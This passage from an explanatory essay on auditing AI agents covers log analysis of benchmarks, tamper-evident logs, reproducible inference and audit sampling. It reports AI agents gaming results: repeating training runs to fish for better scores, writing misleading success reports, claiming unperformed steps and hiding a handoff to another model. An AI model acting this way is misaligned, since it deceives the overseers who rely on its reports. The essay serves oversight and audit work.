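Failures differed just as much. One web-browsing benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Docent found agents taking actions that would be very costly outside a test, such as booking a flight with the wrong card. It also found that some failures weren't entirely the agent's fault. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file.

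The researchers also found from the logs that an agent supplied with the official version of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real test questions among its worked examples. They had already paid for the runs, but they dropped that set of results.

Kapoor and colleagues then manually checked a sample of the logs that Docent had flagged. This measures Docent's precision but not its recall, so the number of shortcuts and costly mistakes it missed is unknown.

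### Scores that were too low

A score can also hide an agent's competence. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines the airline section of TAU-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated passenger. It uses pass^5, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would score only about 33%, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

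The researchers searched the logs for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and used two language models to assess whether the marking had been fair. After checking each task by hand, they concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated passenger ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or marking errors. Removing these tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty half.

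Removing tasks that agents fail always raises the score, so the doubling alone doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty. The manual check is better evidence, and another team had independently found many of the same faults.

The logs also showed a difference between models with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the passenger pushed the agent to break the airline's policy, for example by giving an undeserved refund. GPT-4 Turbo broke the policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though their pass^5 scores were roughly equal. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but the difference would matter to an airline choosing between the two.

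A benchmark score can include the work of more than one model. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It treated some science questions as risky and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. A separate log entry recorded the switch, but the answer did not mention it. The evaluators noticed and compared Fable 5 with other models both on the tasks it had done alone and on those where Opus had helped.

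### Publishing the logs

Outsiders can find such problems only if they can see the individual runs. Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, and Kirgis and colleagues note that several leading coding benchmarks have begun to do the same. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) says that most benchmarks still publish only overall scores. It proposes a much simpler alternative to full logs, a single file with a row for each agent and task, showing the result, the model and the software around it. Evaluators already have this data, so publishing it would take almost no extra work. The file would have shown that nearly every agent failed the same TAU-bench tasks, but not why they failed.

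Many evaluators don't fully describe their tests. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how much detail they gave about running the tests. Papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for older benchmark types, and none of the agent papers reported costs. The scoring scheme has only five fields, and its designers aren't sure it is the right one, so the missing details are more informative than the averages.

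Developers have reasons to withhold logs. Future models could learn the test answers from them, and the logs may contain trade secrets or private data. Kirgis and colleagues think that with every new model, developers should remove sensitive details from the logs and give independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that it did not consider any of them a robust measurement of the model's abilities. Anyone who copies only the figures into a chart leaves out that warning.

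### Comparing research write-ups with the experiments

AI agents that do research often write the summaries of their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method recently published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent's model had seen this method before.

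Both agents wrote up their work as a success. Epoch's researchers compared the reports with the experiments and with transcripts of the models' reasoning:

| | Write-up | Experimental record |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's results | An improvement, with reruns mentioned only in passing and for some measures | No real improvement. The agent repeated near-identical training runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" |
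| Sol's results | An improvement, with no mention of reruns | A small real gain, inflated by near-identical reruns |
| Originality, both models | A detailed account of a new method, with little credit to earlier work | Reasoning that showed the agents had built on existing methods |

Repeating a run can make a useless method look good because training results vary by chance. Suppose such a method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of ten runs will average about 51.5. If the agent reports only that run, the reader sees a gain of 1.5 points and can't tell that there were nine other runs.

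Epoch's researchers excluded the gains from reruns. Sol's method made training much slower, so they also compared scores after similar amounts of training time. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it achieved only 15% when they adjusted for training time.

Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. They are unsure whether the agents were cheating, confused or inconsistent, although in the transcripts both agents recognised that reruns would inflate their scores. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better, but it had probably learnt about the human method in training. It never mentioned that method in its write-up, though the log recorded it searching the starting code for the method's abbreviation.

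Epoch tested only one research problem, so its results don't show how often AI reports are misleading in general. A larger study at Carnegie Mellon University suggests that misleading reports are common. Nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems, and EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 114 of the 135 papers had integrity defects. According to Inc. Russia, most of these described steps that the system had not carried out. Some gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs, and in 21 cases the system had narrowed the problem without saying so.

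In both studies, the evaluators could compare the papers with a record of the work. A journal that received only the finished paper could check whether the argument made sense but could not have discovered Sol's reruns.

### When a model checks another model's work

People can't read all these logs, so they increasingly ask other models to do it. The checkers have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well models find errors in public policy studies. Early reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July one reached 99% on papers that each contained a single error. These figures cover types of error the researchers had listed in advance.

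Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a long log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They are replying to critics who object that a model reading the log may be as unreliable as the agent that produced it. A separate study offers evidence for their argument. Its agents spent six days on unpublished research questions and had AI reviewers criticise their drafts. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that these reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later found. The agents largely failed to fix them, and their final reports cited the most lenient reviewer. Ryan Greenblatt has observed that models often admit to unfinished work when asked directly, which also suggests that a checker can find what a writer left out.

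The greater difficulty is that the writer and the checker may miss the same things. Let a be the chance that the writer misses an important event, b the chance that the checker misses it, and ρ the correlation between the two. The chance that both miss it is:

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If the model that writes a summary and the model that checks it each miss 10% of events, and their misses are independent, 1% of events escape both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% escape both. If they always miss the same events, the correlation is 1 and the checker adds nothing. Testing the two models separately measures their miss rates but not the correlation, so a checker that finds 90% of errors planted by other people may still find few of the writer's omissions.

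Clio's validation contains a likely example. Clio was 94% accurate on ordinary topics but 84% accurate on harmful ones, and Tamkin and colleagues think this was partly because Claude is evasive about harmful subjects. They believe the evasiveness affected both Clio's handling of the test chats and the quality of the chats themselves, which Claude had also written.

The Carnegie Mellon study raises a similar question. Its judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine systems under test. Inc. Russia reports how many of each system's 15 papers passed the integrity check:

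| System | Papers without an integrity defect |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 |
| Six other systems | 0 |

Astra is a very strong model and may have written the most honest papers. But the same scores could arise if it missed faults in its own papers that it flagged in others. It judged every paper four times, which reduces random errors but wouldn't correct for faults it missed every time. Scientists who reviewed its verdicts agreed with it on scientific quality in about two-thirds of cases. A second judge from another developer would help to show whether Astra scored its own papers too highly, though models from different companies may still share some weaknesses.

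A checker can also use evidence that the writer didn't select. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a project in which AI agents published 936 studies. Reviewers that had only the text missed errors in the experimental code. When the agents set up their own journal, running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they only read the papers.

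Even a perfect checker can't find an event that the log never recorded. *Transect* (2026), a tool that turns long agent logs into reports with links to the original entries, can help evaluators see where the records are incomplete. If a log doesn't show when a tool failed, for example, evaluators can record these failures in future logs and see what the agent does after them.

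## How an auditor can recompute a summary from the raw data

Most of the failures in the earlier cases came to light because someone still had the raw data and compared them with the report. Sometimes this was luck. Tripadvisor, for example, didn't keep hotel reviews online so that Which? could test its summaries. An organisation can instead plan for recomputation, which means producing an indicator or summary again from the raw data and comparing the results. A complete audit design has seven steps:

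1. Save each raw record as it arrives, in a form that reveals any later change.
2. When a step removes or replaces a value, keep the original and the reason.
3. Record which data, code, model, prompt and settings produced each report.
4. Link each statement in a written summary to the records that support it.
5. Have someone independent rerun the pipeline and explain the differences.
6. Check a random sample of raw records by hand, including removed ones.
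7. Plant records with known failures and count how many reach the report.

The organisation does the first four steps every day, and an outside auditor does the rest from time to time. Election officials, statistics agencies and drug manufacturers already use parts of this design.

### Storing raw data so that changes show

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common choice, the fingerprint is always 256 bits long. Changing even one digit in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. An auditor who receives a file's fingerprint on Monday can therefore check on Friday that the file hasn't changed, without having kept a copy.

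A log of many records can chain the fingerprints together. If r(i) is record number i and H is the hash function, the fingerprint after that record is:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), r(i))

Suppose record 41 in the pump company's log is site 41's reading of 80 degrees. If someone changes it to 50, the fingerprint h(41) changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. The company could hide the change by recalculating the whole chain, so each day it should send the latest fingerprint to its auditor. From then on, the company can add records, but the auditor can detect changes to old ones. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind, called append-only logs, to help expose falsely issued website security certificates.

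The fingerprints show only that something changed, so the company also needs a backup to restore the old value. Fingerprints can't reveal a record that never entered the log. The company should therefore log an entry for each of the 100 sites every day, using "no reading received" where necessary, so that there is a record for each of the four silent pumps.

An append-only log seems to conflict with privacy laws that let people have their data erased. To avoid this, an organisation can keep personal data in ordinary storage and put only fingerprints in the log. It makes each fingerprint from the record plus a long random number, because otherwise an outsider could work out a patient's blood pressure by trying every plausible value until the fingerprint matched. To erase a patient's data, the organisation deletes the record and the random number, then logs the date and the reason. An auditor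 can still see that a record existed and when it was erased. But nobody can recheck a summary of erased data, so the log doesn't help the patient whose clinic has deleted the recording.

People also object to the cost of storage. The table gives rough figures, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte per month:

| One year of raw data | Size | Monthly cost of storing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 temperature sensors, one 16-byte reading a minute | 0.8 GB | 2 cents |
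| Sound recordings of 5,500 fifteen-minute medical visits | 20 GB | 40 cents |
| Video from 500 police officers, 800 hours each | 800,000 GB | $16,000 |

Numbers, text and speech cost too little to store for storage to be a good reason to delete the raw data. Video costs more, so a department might keep only a random sample plus anything connected with a case or complaint. Protecting the data may cost more than storing them. Even software logs can contain sensitive identifiers and details of a company's internal network, according to *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on using language models to analyse such logs.

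### Recording what the pipeline did

When the pump company's filter removes site 41's reading, it should move the reading to a discard file with a note such as "80 degrees, removed by filter, more than three standard deviations from the mean". Anyone who knows the safety limit can see the problem from that note. A note that said only "outlier" would be much less useful because it wouldn't identify the rule. The report should also state how many readings the filter removed. Farman complained that NASA's system had no monthly count of removed readings.

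For each decision, Fadlallah's cleaning agent records the suspected problem, the evidence, the requirement that the data should meet, the rule that tests it, the action, the agent's confidence and the origin of the decision.

A provenance record does the same job for the whole report. It is a log of everything that produced an output:

| Item | Example for the pump report | Why an auditor needs it |
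|---|---|---|
| Data | Fingerprint of the day's raw file | To confirm that the rerun uses the same readings |
| Code | Exact version of the filter and imputation programs | A later version may remove different readings |
| Model | Full version name and date, not just the brand | Vendors update models under the same name |
| Prompt | The complete text, including the table the model received | The model may never have seen the missing event |
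| Settings | Temperature, random seed, length limit | These affect the wording and how much fits |
| Computing setup | Type of chip and serving software | These can change the output too |
| Output | The first draft and the published version | To separate the model's errors from an editor's |

Ma and colleagues found that papers often under-report prompts and model settings, so two papers can give the same kind of score for work that isn't comparable. A company that writes a routine daily summary has even less reason than a researcher to record these details unless someone requires it. Saving them automatically is easy because the software already needs them to run.

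The next step is to link each statement to its evidence. The sentence "All 100 sites operated within limits" would need links to 100 raw readings within the limits, but the raw file has only 94 such readings. A simple program could count the links and reject the sentence.

Links from a summary's sentences to the raw records can also be wrong. In Fadlallah's experiment, checking sources reduced the share of cleaning rules that had no support, but individual decisions still matched the sources they cited only weakly. An auditor should therefore open a sample of links and check that each record supports the sentence linked to it.

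To find events that the summary omits, the auditor needs to start from the raw file and check it against the summary. A program lists the important events in the file, such as every reading over 70 degrees and every missing reading, and looks for a summary sentence linked to each one. Any event without a linked sentence is a possible omission.

### Why a language model may give different text on a rerun

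An auditor who reruns a filter on the same file should get the same figures, but a language model often produces a different summary from the same input, so it is harder to tell whether a difference means someone has changed something.

A rerun can produce a different summary partly because language models deliberately use randomness. A model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token and then usually picking one partly at random. The operator can fix the random seed to make these picks repeatable, or set the temperature to zero so that the model always takes the most probable token. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed controls only the picks, and the probabilities themselves can vary between runs.

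AI summaries of the same data can vary because computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition, and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model does billions of such additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ.

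The order of the additions can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. To save money, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch is larger at busy times. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that varying batch size was the main cause of varying answers at temperature zero. They asked a model the same question 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. When they changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were the same.

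That solution slows the server down. *CoRun* (2026) measured a loss of up to 74% in the amount of text a server could produce, and later work has looked for cheaper methods:

- *LLM-42* (2026) lets the model write quickly, checks the result with a slower repeatable method, and goes back if they differ. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the extra cost is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable output.
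- *CoRun* uses padding and scheduling, on the grounds that the output doesn't need to be the same for every possible batch.
- *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and the layout of the computation for each installation. A protected request then gives exactly the same output with standard software components, whatever else is in the batch.

Exact repetition is therefore possible, but *BlockLock* (November 2026) notes that current serving systems don't provide it. A selective method would suit audits well because a hospital could limit the extra overhead to summaries that enter a patient's record.

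Repeatable output is good evidence that a summary came from the stated model, prompt and data. If the auditor's rerun has the same fingerprint as the published text, it's very unlikely that someone edited the text afterwards. But a matching rerun doesn't show that the summary is good, because a model that leaves out a systolic pressure of 177 would leave it out every time.

### Comparing facts when the wording varies

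When an auditor can't reproduce a summary exactly, they have to compare its facts with the raw data. The auditor should list the important events from the raw data before reading any summary, because a fluent summary can influence what seems important. They then note how each summary treats each event.

Suppose the pump company's other hot reading came from site 63, and a language model that receives the raw file writes three summaries:

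- A: "All 100 sites operated within limits."
- B: "Two sites exceeded 70 degrees."
- C: "Sites 41 and 63 ran at 80 degrees, and four sites sent no data."

| Event in the raw file | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 41 at 80 degrees | Contradicted | Reported without the site | Reported |
| Site 63 at 80 degrees | Contradicted | Reported without the site | Reported |
| No reading from four sites | Contradicted | Missing | Reported |

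A fourth summary could use entirely different words from C and still have the same column. The auditor also needs a rule for how closely a summary's numbers must match the raw data. "About 80" is close enough for a reading of 80, but the home-monitoring summary that gave 150 for a peak of 188 should count as wrong.

Another language model can do much of this matching, as long as people check a sample of its decisions. It should preferably come from a different developer than the model that wrote the summary, because two models from the same developer may miss the same things.

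Variation between runs can help an auditor work out why a summary omitted an event. If 19 of 20 reruns include the event, the omission was probably chance, and generating several drafts might prevent it. If none of the reruns includes it, the auditor should check the prompt and the data the model received, since an earlier step may have removed the event.

Vendors eventually withdraw their models, which makes an exact rerun impossible. The auditor can still compare the saved summary with the raw data and rerun the filter and every other step that doesn't use the model. Saving the model's exact input matters most, because it shows whether an event missing from the summary reached the model. If a newer model writes a good summary from the same input, then the input contained enough information, but this doesn't show why the old model failed.

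For important reports, an organisation could choose a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that training produces) and keep a copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which costs about $20 a month to store at the price above. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but an auditor would also need permission to run them. A customer of any vendor can at least run a standard set of test records through a model before it becomes unavailable and save the results.

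### Giving an outsider access

The auditor should first rerun the pipeline exactly as the provenance record describes it. If the figures don't match the report, either the provenance record is incomplete or someone changed the data, the code or the report.

If they do match, the auditor reruns the pipeline with different steps switched off, sometimes several at once. The pump company's filter hid the two hot readings and its imputation hid the four silent sites, so the auditor has to switch off both to see everything in the raw file.

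A recomputed summary can differ from the published one even if the report hid nothing. Data may have arrived late, or better software may have corrected an old figure, as when NASA reprocessed its ozone measurements. The auditor should give a cause for each difference and list any unexplained ones separately.

Many organisations won't hand over their raw data, sometimes for good reasons such as patients' privacy. The auditor could work on the organisation's own computers, or send the organisation a program to run and receive only the results. In either case, the organisation must not choose which records the auditor checks. It should give the auditor a fingerprint of the complete file before the auditor picks record numbers at random.

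The organisation also has to prove that each record it hands over belongs to the original file. It can do this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains. For a file of a million records, about 20 intermediate fingerprints are enough to connect any record to the final fingerprint, so the auditor can verify that record without seeing the others.

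### How many records to check

A rerun can show that a step removed 10,000 records, but someone still has to judge whether any of them recorded a real failure. If there are too many of them to read, the auditor needs a sample.

If a share p of the records hides a failure, a randomly chosen record has a probability of 1 − p of being fine. The probability that all n records in a sample are fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, the auditor needs this to be at most 0.05, which gives:

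n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, this is close to 3/p. The table applies it to a file of 1,000,000 records containing 100 failures. The pipeline discarded 10,000 records and kept 990,000.

| Where the auditor samples | Failures there | Share p | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 100 | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| Discard pile, if it holds all the failures | 100 | 1% | 299 |
| Discard pile, if it holds 60 of them | 60 | 0.6% | 498 |
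| Kept records, if they hold the other 40 | 40 | 0.004% | 74,143 |

At three minutes per record, checking 29,956 records would take about 1,500 hours, and checking a sample of 299 would take about 15. The removed records are a good place to start because filters remove unusual values, and failures are often unusual. An auditor can't sample records that the organisation has deleted, which is the strongest practical argument for keeping them.

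The auditor should also check the records that the filter kept. Failures among them are hard to find, as the last row shows, and random sampling is a poor way to look for them. It is usually better to have a program search all the kept records for known danger signs, and to use a smaller random sample to look for problems nobody expected.

Finding no failures in a sample of 299 discarded records gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the discarded records contain one. If there are 10,000 discarded records, up to 99 could still contain failures. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of them, a true failure rate of 1% would appear as 0.8%, and the sample would have to grow from 299 to 373 records for the same confidence.

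An auditor can't find a failure by sampling records if the sensors never captured it, and needs new evidence, such as visits to the pumps. An engineer who picks sites at random needs 39 visits for a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the six failing pumps. This is fewer than the formula gives, because the engineer wouldn't visit a site twice. If the raw file shows which readings are missing, the engineer can start with the four sites that sent none and find a failing pump on the first visit.

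### Planting records with known failures

An auditor can learn from a sample whether the pipeline hides failures, but measuring recall, the share of failures that the final report mentions, requires knowing how many there were. The auditor can add a known number of invented failures to a copy of the raw data, run the pipeline on it, and count how many the report mentions. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them.

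If the report mentions 18 of 20 planted failures, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. If it mentions 180 of 200, the interval narrows to 85% to 94%. The sampling formula also gives the number of planted failures needed to show high recall. To be 95% confident that the pipeline misses less than 5% of failures, the auditor sets p to 0.05 and gets 59, all of which the report must mention.

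The result can help correct a published count. If a report lists 45 real failures and the pipeline's recall is 90%, the true number is probably about 50. This works only if the planted failures are about as hard to detect as the real ones. An auditor who plants a reading of 800 degrees would learn whether the filter removes that value, but little about whether it removes a plausible 80.

The number of planted records also matters, because the pump company's filter keeps hot readings once they are common. If an auditor planted 15 readings of 80 degrees on one day, the filter would keep them and the two real ones. The count of sites over the limit would then appear to have a recall of 100%, although the filter deletes every hot reading on an ordinary day. Planting one or two readings per run, over many runs, would be better.

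The auditor should also plant some odd but harmless records, as Fadlallah did, because a system could achieve perfect recall by reporting every record as a failure. The auditor should run all these tests on a copy of the data, because a planted emergency in the live system could send an ambulance to a healthy patient or end up in the official statistics.

### Election audits and the rule for stopping

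Risk-limiting audits check whether the reported winner of an election really won. Colorado ran the first statewide ones in 2017. The paper ballots are the raw data and the machine count is the summary. Auditors draw ballots at random and read them by hand until they meet a stopping condition set in advance.

One version works like a bet against the reported result. Suppose the machines gave the winner a share s of the votes in a two-candidate race. The auditors start with a score of 1. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 2s, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − s). After w ballots for the winner and l for the loser, the score is:

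T = (2s)ʷ × (2(1 − s))ˡ

If the winner reportedly got 60% of the vote, these multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8. The auditors confirm the result once T reaches 20. If T never reaches 20, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine count.

The rule limits the risk of confirming a wrong winner to 5%. Suppose the race was a tie. Each ballot is then equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or 0.8, so on average the score stays at 1. Because the score never goes negative, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20; otherwise the average would rise above 1. If the reported winner actually lost, each ballot is more likely to lower the score than raise it, so the chance is even smaller. The auditors can therefore check the score after every ballot and stop as soon as it reaches 20, whereas checking an ordinary statistical test that often would raise the risk of a false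 confirmation.

If the winner really got 60% of the vote, auditors need to check about 150 ballots on average, even in a large state, compared with about 3,800 if the winner got 52%. They do more work when the race is close, which is when a small counting error could change the outcome.

Other audits could copy the stopping rule used in election audits. For example, an organisation could be required to keep checking discarded records until it had strong evidence that less than 1% of them hid failures, and to review all of them if it never found that evidence. This would prevent an auditor from stopping early because the first few records looked fine. But an auditor looking for a single omitted account of torture can't ignore small errors, whereas election auditors can ignore a few misread ballots because they only need to check that the right candidate won.

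### Official statistics and drug factories

Since about 2017, UK government statisticians have been replacing hand-edited spreadsheets with what they call reproducible analytical pipelines, which use code for as much as possible of the work between the incoming data and the published tables. Version-control software records every change to the code, and a colleague reviews the code. Where a department publishes its code, outsiders can see which values are dropped and how gaps are filled, but they often can't rerun the code because the survey responses are confidential.

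These pipelines prevent copying mistakes and make reruns easy, but they also repeat a bad rule every time they run. The BLS software that carried April's rents into October would have produced the same wrong result on every rerun. Economists could work out the rule's effect, however, because the rule was visible.

Drug manufacturers have stricter duties to keep raw data. Under the EU's existing rules on good manufacturing practice, raw data include at least all the data used to make decisions about quality. A company that changes or deletes relevant data should document the reason. It must keep the records of each batch for at least a year after the batch expires or five years after an authorised person certifies it, whichever is longer. In a 1993 case against Barr Laboratories, a US federal court rejected retesting a failed sample until it passed and then ignoring the failure. The AI agents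 that repeated training runs and reported the best one would have broken this rule.

| | Raw data | Who checks | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-limiting election audits | Paper ballots | Election officials | Ballots that someone removed or altered before the audit |
| Reproducible analytical pipelines | Survey and administrative data | Colleagues, and outsiders if the code is public | A bad rule that the code applies correctly |
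| Drug manufacturing | Original test results and batch records | The company's quality staff and government inspectors | A test that nobody recorded |

European regulators are now deciding how these manufacturing rules should apply to AI. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which opened in July 2025, covered a new part on AI, Annex 22, and revised rules on documentation and computer systems. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported in February that Annex 22 had drawn about 1,300 comments and that the agency expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. Annex 22 was still a draft on November 4, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

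The draft says companies should not use language models, or any other model whose output can vary, for critical tasks that directly affect patients' safety, product quality or the integrity of data. It is uncertain whether the final version will keep this ban. Responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing such models, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* workshop in the summer of 2026 asked experts what safeguards would be necessary. A model that always gives the same output for the same input would address part of the concern, but it could still make the same omission every time.

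The draft also lets a company test a model less if a person checks its output, but the company must then monitor how consistently that person works and keep records of the checks. These requirements would fill a gap in the guidance on AI medical scribes, which relies on doctors to review notes but produces little evidence of how well they do it.

Checking outputs one at a time may not be enough. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Each rating looked reasonable, and quality staff approved them all. A review of several months of ratings showed that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high-risk. The developers had trained the tool on a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated the problem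 low or medium, and some of those problems should have been rated high. The reviewers could find the pattern only because the company had kept the ratings and could compare sites.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations using such a system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as one on data protection, sets a different period.

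These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them:

| System | Log rules apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or in their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older high-risk systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the rules start |

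The uses in Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Summarizing hotel reviews wouldn't normally be an Annex III use.

Even where the rules apply, the logs may not be enough to recompute a summary. Article 12 requires a system to record relevant events, but for most systems it doesn't say that the log must include the raw input. A log that showed only when the system wrote each summary could satisfy a loose reading of the rule, but an auditor couldn't use it to find what a summary left out.

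The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These logs must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, who verified the result, and the input data for which the search found a match. They don't have to include input data for which the search found nothing. An auditor could use such a log to find wrong matches and measure the system's precision, but not its recall, because the log may omit searches that missed someone.

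The amended Act gives one regulator, the EU's AI Office, strong powers of access to the AI systems it supervises. The office can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to explain its system and appoint independent auditors. It can also order a company to keep any data needed to check compliance, and it can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement. But the minimum period for keeping logs is only six months, so the company may have lawfully deleted the evidence by the time the office starts an investigation.
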